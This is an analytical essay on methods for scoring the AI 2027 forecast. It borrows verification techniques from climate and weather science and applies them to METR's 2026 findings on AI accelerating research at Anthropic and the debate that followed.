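A single multiplier assumes that every event in the scenario comes early or late by the same proportion. But the numbers in *AI 2027* did not come from a single model, so there was no strong reason to expect one correction to fit them all. Lifland told AXRP that the team made its computing forecasts early and put them straight into the story. It did most of the work on the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. These later forecasts influenced the spacing of the milestones but mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

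The multiplier also doesn't measure whether events happened through the predicted mechanism. OpenAI could have reached the predicted revenue by selling advertisements instead of coding agents, and it would still have counted as on schedule. Before calculating a pace, Kokotajlo and Lifland do ask whether events are roughly on track or moving in a different direction altogether. But they give no rule for deciding, and a forecaster who has spent years on a scenario may be slow to conclude that events have diverged from it.

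Differences between categories can help with that decision. In February, the paces ranged from 0.17 for research speed-up to about 1.16 for revenue, so the average of 0.65 described neither. If every category had been near 0.65, a late schedule would have been a natural explanation. When the spread is wide, a scorer should first check for bad measurements and revised baselines, which explained much of why the research speed-up figure was so low.

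If the spread remains, its importance depends on where it occurs in the causal chain. If computing power grows on schedule for several years while AI capabilities fall further behind, the added computing power is producing less capability than the scenario assumed. Moving all the dates back by the same proportion would not correct that error. A lag in public attention matters much less for the takeoff forecast because the research loop doesn't depend on it.

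## Telling a late schedule from a wrong mechanism

A pace multiplier below 1 has at least two possible explanations. The inputs that drive the scenario, such as computing power, may have arrived late, or they may have arrived on time and had less effect than expected. Climate scientists had the same problem when they checked old forecasts of global warming, and their solution is a good starting point for scorers.

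### Adjusting for the inputs

A warming forecast combines a guess about future emissions with an estimate of how strongly the climate responds to them. Emissions depend on economies and governments, which climate modellers don't claim to predict. The effect of emissions on the planet's energy balance is called radiative forcing. A forecast can get the forcing wrong and the response right, or the reverse.

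Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 against the temperatures that followed. They first compared warming over time. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its warming trend and the observed one included zero. Ten passed, four projected warming that was too fast, and three projected warming that was too slow.

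They then compared warming with the forcing that produced it, using a measure called the implied transient climate response, or implied TCR:

implied TCR = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is roughly how much the planet would warm by the time carbon dioxide had doubled. If temperature rises by 0.2°C while forcing rises by 0.4 watts, the implied TCR is 1.85°C. A model that projected twice the forcing and twice the warming would give the same figure. 14 of the 17 projections passed this test.

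The best-known projections in the set come from a 1988 paper by James Hansen of NASA, who ran one climate model with three emissions scenarios. A skill score of 1 means a projection matched observations perfectly, and a score below 0 means it did worse than a prediction of no change.

| Hansen's scenario | Assumed emissions | Growth in forcing | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
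|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 97% too fast | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Middle, "perhaps the most plausible" | 27% too fast | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Drastic cuts | Almost none after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Hansen's Scenario B overestimated warming by about 54%, which critics have cited as a failure of the model. About half of that error came from forcing that was about 27% too high. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves warming per unit of forcing about 21% too high, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Most of the case against the model rested on emissions that didn't happen, though the model may still have been somewhat too sensitive.

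Scenario C came closest to the real temperatures, so someone who looked only at temperatures would have chosen it, even though it assumed emissions cuts that nobody made. McKitrick (2020), an economist and a critic of climate models, removed the effects of volcanic eruptions and El Niño from the record and found that C was the only one of the three scenarios whose trend still matched.

C also failed the second test, but this is weak evidence about the model, which was the same in all three scenarios. Oceans respond slowly, so the planet keeps warming for a while after forcing levels off. Dividing that warming by a small change in forcing gives too high a figure. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, points out in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction works poorly when forcing doesn't grow in a nearly straight line.

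A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell had the opposite problem. It scored 0.91 on warming over time but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing, because Mitchell overestimated the climate's sensitivity and underestimated the forcing. Several other 1970s models got the temperature right in the same way. They ignored the heat that oceans absorb, which made them too sensitive, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low.

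The rise from 10 passes to 14 doesn't strongly support the models, because the average skill score was 0.69 under both tests. Forcing is harder to measure than temperature, so the second test has wider margins of error, and a projection can pass because the data are too imprecise to rule it out. For one 1970 model, the skill score for warming per unit of forcing could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94.

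McKitrick argued that even these margins were too narrow. When two quantities both rise steadily, an ordinary regression can make them look closely related whatever the cause. He compared year-to-year changes instead and got ranges so wide that they included zero. He concluded that the records were too short to estimate the response. He admitted that his method discards information about slow effects, which is a serious drawback because most of the climate's response is slow. But his warning applies even more to AI, where scorers have only a few years of data and both computing power and test scores rise every year.

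### Carrying the test over to AI

Suppose a scenario predicts that an index of AI capability will rise 5 points each time computing power doubles, and that computing power will double twice a year. The index would then rise 10 points a year, or 40 points in four years. Here are three possible results after the first year. The last column assumes that computing power doubles twice a year from then on.

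| Result after a year | Points per doubling | Diagnosis | Total time to reach 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points after one doubling | 5 | Late schedule | 4.5 years |
| 5 points after two doublings | 2.5 | Wrong link | 8 years |
| 10 points after four doublings | 2.5 | Right date through cancelling errors | 7 years |

The first world loses only half a year if chip deliveries recover, while the third is three years behind as soon as companies slow their chip purchases. A scorer who checked only the date would miss this, giving the first two results the same grade and calling the third a success.

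A link half as strong as the scenario assumed delays the outcome if it leads there directly, but if it is part of a feedback loop, the loop may die out. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement 1.2 times as large, so the gains run 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on. At half strength they run 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2.5. The scorer should therefore put the measured strength back into the scenario and check whether the takeoff still happens.

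The choice of input also matters more than it does for climate. Hansen's model took emissions as given, but in a takeoff scenario AI helps produce its own inputs, because companies buy chips with the money AI earns. If computing power is late because an earthquake damaged a chip factory, the scenario has a late schedule. If it is late because AI agents earned a tenth of the forecast amount, an earlier link in the mechanism has failed.

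Some inputs already include the effect the scorer wants to test. Forecasters often use "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research mainly by improving that efficiency. A scorer who measured progress per doubling of effective compute could therefore find the predicted value even if AI had contributed nothing to research. The test needs physical computing power as its input, with software efficiency as a separate result.

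### Separating timing from size

Many scenarios give a curve or a series of events without a measured input. A scorer can still measure the timing and size errors separately, but not by comparing the forecast with the outcome date by date.

Suppose a scenario predicts ten large AI-run cyberattacks in June and none in other months, and the ten attacks come in August. The squared error is 100 for June and 100 for August, or 200 in total. A forecast of no attacks would have an error of only 100. Weather forecasters call this the double penalty. According to *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, a forecast that puts the right feature in the wrong place counts as both a false alarm and a miss, so it does worse than a forecast without the feature. The error would still be 200 if the attacks had come in December, because this score doesn't measure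 how late they were.

Hydrologists face this problem when a predicted flood arrives a few hours after the real one. *Disentangling timing and amplitude errors in streamflow simulations* (Seibert, Ehret and Zehe, 2016) compares the rising and falling parts of the predicted flood with the same parts of the real one. It measures the errors in timing and height separately because they point to different faults. If the predicted flood has the right height but always comes late, the modeller should check how the model moves water downstream. Separate measurements also serve different users, since people defending dikes need the height and reservoir operators need the timing.

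In a test on six years of data from a small alpine catchment, separating timing errors from size errors helped to diagnose the model but did not make its forecasts more useful. Seibert and colleagues used past errors to draw uncertainty ranges around the simulated flow. The ranges that included timing errors were wider and performed worse statistically than those based on ordinary size errors.

Weather researchers have also combined the two kinds of error in a single score. *A displacement and amplitude score employing an optical flow technique* (Keil and Craig, 2009) uses a program that shifts and deforms a rainfall forecast until it matches the observed rain. The distance it has to move the rain is the displacement error, and any remaining difference in intensity is the amplitude error. If the predicted and observed rain are further apart than a set maximum search distance, the program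 doesn't match them, and the forecast gets a miss and a false alarm.

An AI scorer could set a maximum delay in the same way. Suppose the limit is 24 months and the penalty for an unmatched event is 2 points, one for the miss and one for the false alarm. If the penalty for lateness rises evenly up to the limit, it is half a point for an event that comes 6 months late and 1.5 points for one that comes 18 months late. After 24 months, the forecaster gets the full 2-point penalty and the event no longer counts as merely late. The limit should depend on the claim, because two years is a long delay for a product launch but a short one for a change in a country's electricity supply.

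### How free warping can excuse any error

Statisticians have a more flexible tool called time warping. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with the growth of girls, some of whom have their growth spurt at about nine and others at about 14. A plain average of their growth curves shows a long, low spurt that no girl has. A statistician instead stretches or compresses each girl's timeline until the spurts line up, then compares their strength. A pace multiplier, which stretches the whole timeline by one factor, is the simplest kind of warping apart from a plain shift.

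If the time axis can be stretched freely by different amounts along the curve, the stretching can hide errors unrelated to timing. Marron and colleagues took two bell-shaped curves that peaked at the same moment but had different heights. Free warping reduced the mismatch from 0.500 to 0.024, although neither curve was late. When they allowed only a single shift, the method correctly left the timing unchanged. Statisticians call this distortion pinching. Wu (2026), in *Sobolev-Regularized Objective Functions for Robust Pairwise Alignment of Functional Data*, describes it as a warp that nearly stops time in some places and speeds it up in others to match the heights.

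Takeoff curves are even easier to excuse, because most of them only rise, and a scorer who can freely stretch and compress the time axis can match any steadily rising curve to any other with the same starting and final values. Suppose a scenario predicts that an index will double each year, going from 10 to 20, 40 and 80 over three years. The real index rises in a straight line, from 10 to 33, 57 and 80. The scorer could match the two perfectly by reporting that the world ran at 1.7 times the scenario's pace in the first year, then at 0.8 and then at 0.5. That match would hide the scenario's mistake in predicting that growth would accelerate.

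Even a simple shift can be ambiguous, because a scorer can attribute the same revenue shortfall to revenue being low or being late. *Review of Functional Data Analysis* (2015) makes the general point that when both timing and size vary, nobody can separate them without further assumptions. The scorer should therefore choose those assumptions before seeing the data.

*Amercing* (Herrmann and Webb, 2021) uses a small example to compare several ways to limit warping. The first series contains five 1s and a single −1. The −1 comes one step later in the second series and two steps later in the third. The table shows how different each of these two series appears from the first.

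| Rule | One step late | Two steps late |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited warping | 0 | 0 |
| Warping by at most one step | 0 | 8 |
| A charge of 1 for each adjustment | 2 | 4 |
| No warping | 8 | 8 |

With a fixed window, a short delay gets no penalty and a slightly longer one gets the maximum. Penalizing each adjustment makes the total penalty rise with the delay, but the scorer must choose the size of the penalty per adjustment. In this example, setting it to 4 or more has the same effect as banning warping.

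A penalty on delay is also biased against scenarios whose long delay really does have a simple cause. Wu notes that many older penalties have this bias, and instead penalizes how quickly the pace changes. Applied to a takeoff scenario, his approach would not penalize a steady half pace, but would heavily penalize a pace that jumped between 0.3 and 2 whenever that was needed to fit the data.

The most useful limit when scoring an AI scenario is to allow only one timing correction for each causal chain. Suppose coding automation comes six months late and the predicted speed-up in research comes 30 months late. If each prediction gets its own correction, both look right but late. A shared correction of six months still leaves the research speed-up two years late, which shows that the link between coding and research is weaker or slower than predicted.

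### Order and signatures

Stretching a scenario's timeline changes when events happen but not their order, so lateness can't explain events that happen in the wrong order. If automated coding is supposed to cause faster research, research should not speed up by the predicted amount before AI does much of the coding. World3's standard run fails this kind of test because the death rate rose in 2020 without the earlier industrial decline that was supposed to cause the rise.

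A correct order is weaker evidence for a mechanism than a wrong order is against it. A random guess at the order of three events is right one time in six, and a rival explanation may predict the same order. The definitions of some events also nearly guarantee their order. An AI that can replace the best human researchers will almost certainly be able to replace software engineers, so a forecaster deserves little credit for putting the Automated Coder before the Superhuman AI Researcher.

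A wrong order matters only if the earlier event was supposed to cause the later one. The research loop in *AI 2027*, for example, would still hold if China's theft came after OpenBrain automated its coding. Scorers must also date events by when they happened inside companies. If a company uses a coding model for eight months before releasing it, going by the release date could make the faster research appear to come before the model that caused it.

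A signature is an effect that one proposed mechanism would produce and the others wouldn't. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Scientists can therefore test the cause of the warming by measuring the temperature of the stratosphere, even if the warming comes earlier or later than forecast.

For AI research, progress per unit of computing power is a good signature. If AI is doing the research, that ratio should rise after a company adopts better AI tools, and rise least on projects where staff can't use them. If the growth comes from chips, the ratio should stay about the same.

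Suppose a scorer thinks the signature has a 70% chance of appearing if AI is the cause and a 10% chance if chips are. Finding it multiplies the odds in favour of AI by seven, so a scorer who started at 50% should move to about 88%.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa, lists several measurements that could serve as signatures. Researchers can run repeated randomized trials of AI's effect on productivity, survey company staff, or give older models the tasks people now assign to newer ones. None of these measurements depends on a calendar date, but evaluators usually need a company's help to make them, as METR did at Anthropic.

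### When several curves fit the same data

These tests don't help when the data can't yet separate the rival explanations. For example, the blogger titotal, whose critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model led to one of the corrections described earlier, fitted two curves to METR's 11 measurements of the time horizon. Both curved upwards, had three adjustable parameters, and matched the data about equally well. But one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a time horizon of only a few months.

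The infinite curve was a fitted version of the one in the team's model, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever its starting value. A Reddit user reran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The starting horizon should have mattered more, because it was one of the few numbers in the model that had been measured directly.

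titotal then drew six curves with six different stories behind them, and endorsed none of them. The fastest reached the forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder in mid-2026, and the slowest levelled off and never did. Data since then have ruled some of them out. Two of the curves had AI completing tasks of one and a half months by mid-2026 with 80% success, but in November it managed about one work week at 50%. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, now looks too slow, because it would have put the 50% horizon below two working days. The curves that remain still range from mid-2027 to never.

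Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded in their reply that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary" and that the model should ideally have allowed for several. But they found titotal's alternative less plausible. They expected doublings to become easier at long horizons, since going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seemed easier than going from one day to ten. They defended their model as the "least bad" timelines model available. They would have liked more evidence for each part of it, but thought that leaving out important factors for lack of data would have made it worse.

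They had a reasonable case for publishing, because people planning for AI have to use some forecast, and titotal declined to offer one. But even the least bad model available can be too flexible to test.

Another of titotal's objections was a better test of the mechanism. The model contains an equation for how much AI speeds up research, and titotal applied it to past years. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was already 66% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the model's forecasters had put AI's contribution over roughly that period at 3–30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they hadn't looked closely at this part of the critique, which mostly concerned an older version of the model. Any scorer can use the same method, because an equation for a causal link also has implications for the past that can be checked now.

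### One mechanism, two very different dates

A single mechanism can also produce very different dates. One of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's newer model sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049 without changing the causal story.

If no Automated Coder has arrived by 2030, a defender of the forecast can therefore keep the mechanism and change the parameter, and may be right to do so. To keep this from excusing every missed date, the forecaster should publish a range for the parameter along with the date, and the scorer should check the parameter directly. If later measurements fall outside the range, the forecaster was wrong about the mechanism as well as the schedule.

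Kwa doubts that anyone can measure the time horizon precisely enough to settle this parameter, so he built a model without it. His model has eight parameters and a median date in 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research and development. It follows Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of work automated)

He put the share at 25–50% in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2. He set another parameter, the growth in effective compute needed to raise the share from 50% to 73%, at about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. The link between compute and the share is a much better target for scoring than the year 2032, because evaluators could measure both as they change and check whether it holds, even if progress is slow.

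Kwa wanted to test the simpler model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025 that there was hardly any effect to measure. The simpler model's agreement with the larger one is also limited support, since he took its structure from the larger model and based his parameter values partly on other timelines models.

### Choosing a verdict

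A scorer can apply the tests in the order of the columns below, starting with the inputs. The limit on delay, the expected order and the signatures have to be on record before the results come in.

| Inputs | Effect per unit of input | Order and signatures | Verdict and what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured, or the data fit several explanations | Unclear | Unclear | No verdict yet; name the measurement that would decide |
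| Late for reasons outside the scenario | As predicted | As predicted | Late schedule; keep the mechanism, move the dates and score the miss |
| Late because an earlier link produced too little | As predicted | As predicted for the later links | Wrong earlier link; credit only the links that held |
| On time | Right size after a longer delay, but within the limit | As predicted | Late schedule; revise the delay between cause and effect |
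| On time | Too small, or still absent at the limit | Any | Wrong link; rerun the scenario with the measured strength |
| Early | Too small | Any | Right date through cancelling errors; credit the date but not the link |
| On time | As predicted | Wrong order or missing signature | Right numbers, probably for another reason; look for the rival cause |
| On time | As predicted | As predicted | Evidence for both the mechanism and the schedule |

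## Testing the central mechanism: is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important link in *AI 2027* is the one from automated coding to faster AI research. For a year and a half after the scenario came out, scorers had almost no direct evidence about this link. In November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. Within weeks, forecasters revised their dates in response, and critics disputed what the investigation had measured.

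### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

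The team measured progress using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
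| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

At 1.9, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

METR said the figure may be lower with all developers' models because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, raised the opposite worry, that Anthropic optimizes more heavily for its own benchmarks and so inflates its index. Tests that no developer has seen could settle this. Existing tests are also becoming less useful, since Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of them.

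Outsiders can't easily repeat the main analysis because it depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate before or after it. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. Adding the newest internal models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

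METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It also reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

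Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The algorithmic progress estimates would have been the closest thing to a direct test of the scenario's mechanism. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

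Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, nobody can tell 1.97 from 2, so a company should publish its estimate and range as well as whether it crossed the threshold.

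### Turning the finding into a score for *AI 2027*

Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. One way to get there is to split the doubling into two factors that multiply to 2:

AI's part = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

everything else = 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15

The same calculation gives a speed-up of 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. The team estimated that a speed-up of 1.7 was five months ahead of the scenario. A speed-up of 1.2 would be behind it, because *AI 2027* had AI software research running at 1.5 times its normal speed in early 2026, which would make overall progress 1.25 times as fast if software supplies half of it.

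Most other measures advanced at about 75% of the scenario's pace in the data up to July. If AI was less capable than in the scenario, it's odd that it was speeding up research more. Perhaps moderately capable AI helps research more than the *AI 2027* team assumed. But the same pattern would appear if something other than AI had raised Anthropic's pace.

The finding also contradicted the team's own forecasting model. Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts from it less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

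### Filtering the model to match

The team kept the model and its parameter ranges, but threw away the runs that disagreed with METR. The procedure works like this:

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the existing ranges and run the model. Repeat many times.
2. Keep only the runs in which AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026.
3. Read the dates of later milestones from the runs that remain.

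Fewer than 40 of 1,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version would reach that speed. In the runs that matched, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. These runs usually had AI with good "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In the median case, AI had matched a median human researcher at this skill by September 2026. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because in most of the runs it had kept, the speed-up grew faster than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

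The team compared this with several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
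| Exponential growth in the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears because they rely on much of the same data from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration or the staff exaggerated it, that one error would make several of these dates too early. Lifland and colleagues still all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

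Filtering treats the 1.7 as a fact, but it is an estimate that rests on a guess. Suppose the model's 4% is a fair starting belief, and METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a result if the speed-up was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Out of 1,000 cases, the speed-up would be real in 40, and METR would report it in 24 of those. METR would also report it by mistake in 96 of the other 960. The speed-up would then be real in only 24 of the 120 cases with such a report, or 20%. Forecasters who distrust their own model should start above 4%, and the team had reasons to do so. Still, the February 2027 date is conditional on AI really having sped up progress by 1.7.

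Lifland and colleagues also considered whether different parameter values or a different structure would fix the model, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One leading explanation was that coding AI may already speed up research a great deal when it is only close to being an Automated Coder. If so, the model had the right mechanism but the wrong strength. If part of Anthropic's acceleration had another cause, however, adjusting the model to match it would build that mistake into the next forecasts. Data from 2027 can show which explanation is right, provided the team doesn't change the revised model in the meantime.

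### How much faster would researchers have to be?

Cotra estimated how much research labour would have to speed up for the pace of overall progress to double. Progress comes from software and training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving software takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and experimental compute stays on trend, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the effect, Cotra put the required speed-up in labour at a factor of about 4 to 9.

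She then raised this to about 10, because new ideas get harder to find and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. She compared it to a researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12.

The polls are weak support. Employees answered with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR itself treated the results as very loose evidence. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty judging their own speed-up. So Cotra's match between 10 and 12 is less striking than it first appears.

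Output figures can also be misleading. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents had more than doubled researchers' productivity, provided each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

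The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. By late November he had changed his mind, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, tested the reported speed-ups by asking what a company would give up to keep them. He used a model of Greenblatt's:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes every researcher seven times as fast, a figure Tadepalli used in his earlier, more favourable analysis. Software progress would then speed up by a factor of 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of experimental compute would slow progress by about the same factor, so Anthropic should be willing to lose almost that much compute to keep its AI. Tadepalli calculated that it should also be willing to fire 98% of its researchers to keep its AI. He doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either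 statement.

OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. With 30% less compute, progress runs at 0.7^0.45, or about 85%, of its former speed, and researchers would have to work about 1.3 times as fast to compensate. In Greenblatt's model, a researcher speedup of that size makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

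This is a better question than "how many times faster are you?", because people have to weigh AI against things whose value they know. But it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model, and it concerns a different company. Researchers may also be reluctant to tell their employer how many of their colleagues it could do without. Tadepalli himself expected the true speed-up to be somewhat higher than 1.3. Asking Anthropic's staff the same question, with "no AI at all" as the alternative, would narrow the gap between 1.3 and 12 more than another poll would.

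### Chips for experiments as a rival cause

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, the computing power used to train new models. Tadepalli noticed that it had not ruled out faster growth in *experimental* compute, which researchers use to test ideas before those training runs. In Greenblatt's model, if Anthropic's experimental compute reached twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

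Tadepalli also argued that this had probably happened. If AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, the company gains more from each extra chip to test them on, so it has a strong incentive to provide more. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that experimental compute grows by the same factor as effective labour. The equation above then attributes 55% of the acceleration to labour and 45% to compute. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% cuts AI's share of the whole acceleration to 44%.

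That figure depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its experiments. The next table uses the same equation, on the assumption that AI has made labour four times as effective.

| Experimental compute, compared with its trend | Share due to AI's labour | Share due to compute | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Twice as much | 57% | 23% | 20% |
| Four times as much | 44% | 36% | 20% |

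Chips are scarce, and Anthropic has to buy extra ones or take them from training runs or customers, so it may not have managed the full fourfold increase. But it didn't lack money. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the company's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, against three- or fourfold for OpenAI.

Whether the extra chips count against the mechanism depends on why Anthropic had them. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. If revenue would have paid for the chips anyway, they are a rival cause. Tadepalli's 44% divides credit between inputs and doesn't distinguish these two cases. His calculation is useful for policy either way. He argues that it favours regulations restricting research compute, because the speed-up could not continue at the same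 rate without more chips.

If AI's share were 44%, its part of the doubling would be 2^0.44, or about 1.36, instead of 1.74. By the rough calculation used earlier, *AI 2027* implies 1.25 for early 2026 and 1.45 for the end of the year. The scenario would then be about on schedule on this measure, instead of five months behind events.

New techniques could also explain faster progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers can invent such a technique without help from AI, and progress then speeds up for a while. METR's redacted evidence may rule this out for 2026, but outsiders can't check it.

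On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *AI 2027* gave its first research model a training run at least 40 times as large. Kaplan's statement supports the scenario's view that software can drive progress, but counts against its estimate of the training compute needed. It doesn't settle who or what produced the better algorithms. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is close to Tadepalli's point.

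### Google DeepMind's evidence

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

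Someone who doubts that automating coding speeds up research would expect this result. But about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, so Google DeepMind may have automated much less than the scenario requires before research speeds up. If a claim set the threshold at 90% of new code without saying how much human steering is allowed, scorers would argue about whether it had been met.

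Tadepalli made a different argument, based on Google DeepMind's progress. The company's best public model had been far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI six months earlier, but by November its Gemini 4 models had caught up on many benchmarks. Tadepalli argued that if better internal AI were the main driver of progress, the companies that had it should have pulled further ahead. He conceded that Google DeepMind might still trail on unreleased models. A company can also catch up by using ideas that its rivals have already shown to work, or by spending more on chips. The episode is evidence against the idea that an early lead in automated research determines who wins, but only weak evidence against the idea that AI speeds up research.

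Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, seemed to contradict the October report in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The lab's AI tools may have improved in the meantime, or he may have meant that the lab was releasing models more often, which isn't the same as improving them faster. Because the October report used a measured index and the interview gave no comparable figure, scorers should give the index more weight until the lab updates it.

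Tadepalli called people's reactions to all this "suspiciously asymmetric", and he had a point. Forecasters who moved their dates a year or more earlier in response to METR's figures for one company should also have moved them somewhat later in response to steady progress at another.

### From automated research to superintelligence

Confirming a speed-up at Anthropic would not test the last step in the scenario's causal chain, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. Tadepalli stressed that many people with later forecasts accept that AI may automate AI research. They doubt that the last step would follow quickly, because companies would first need data from other fields. METR looked at progress on well-specified tasks, and its report contains no evidence about that step.

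The team's forecast combines the chance of reaching one milestone with the chance that the next follows soon after. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and a 50% chance to Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of that year. Since the second requires the first, her forecast implies a 71% chance (50 ÷ 70) that the second arrives by the end of 2027 if the first arrives that year. METR's finding is a reason to raise the 70% but not the 71%.

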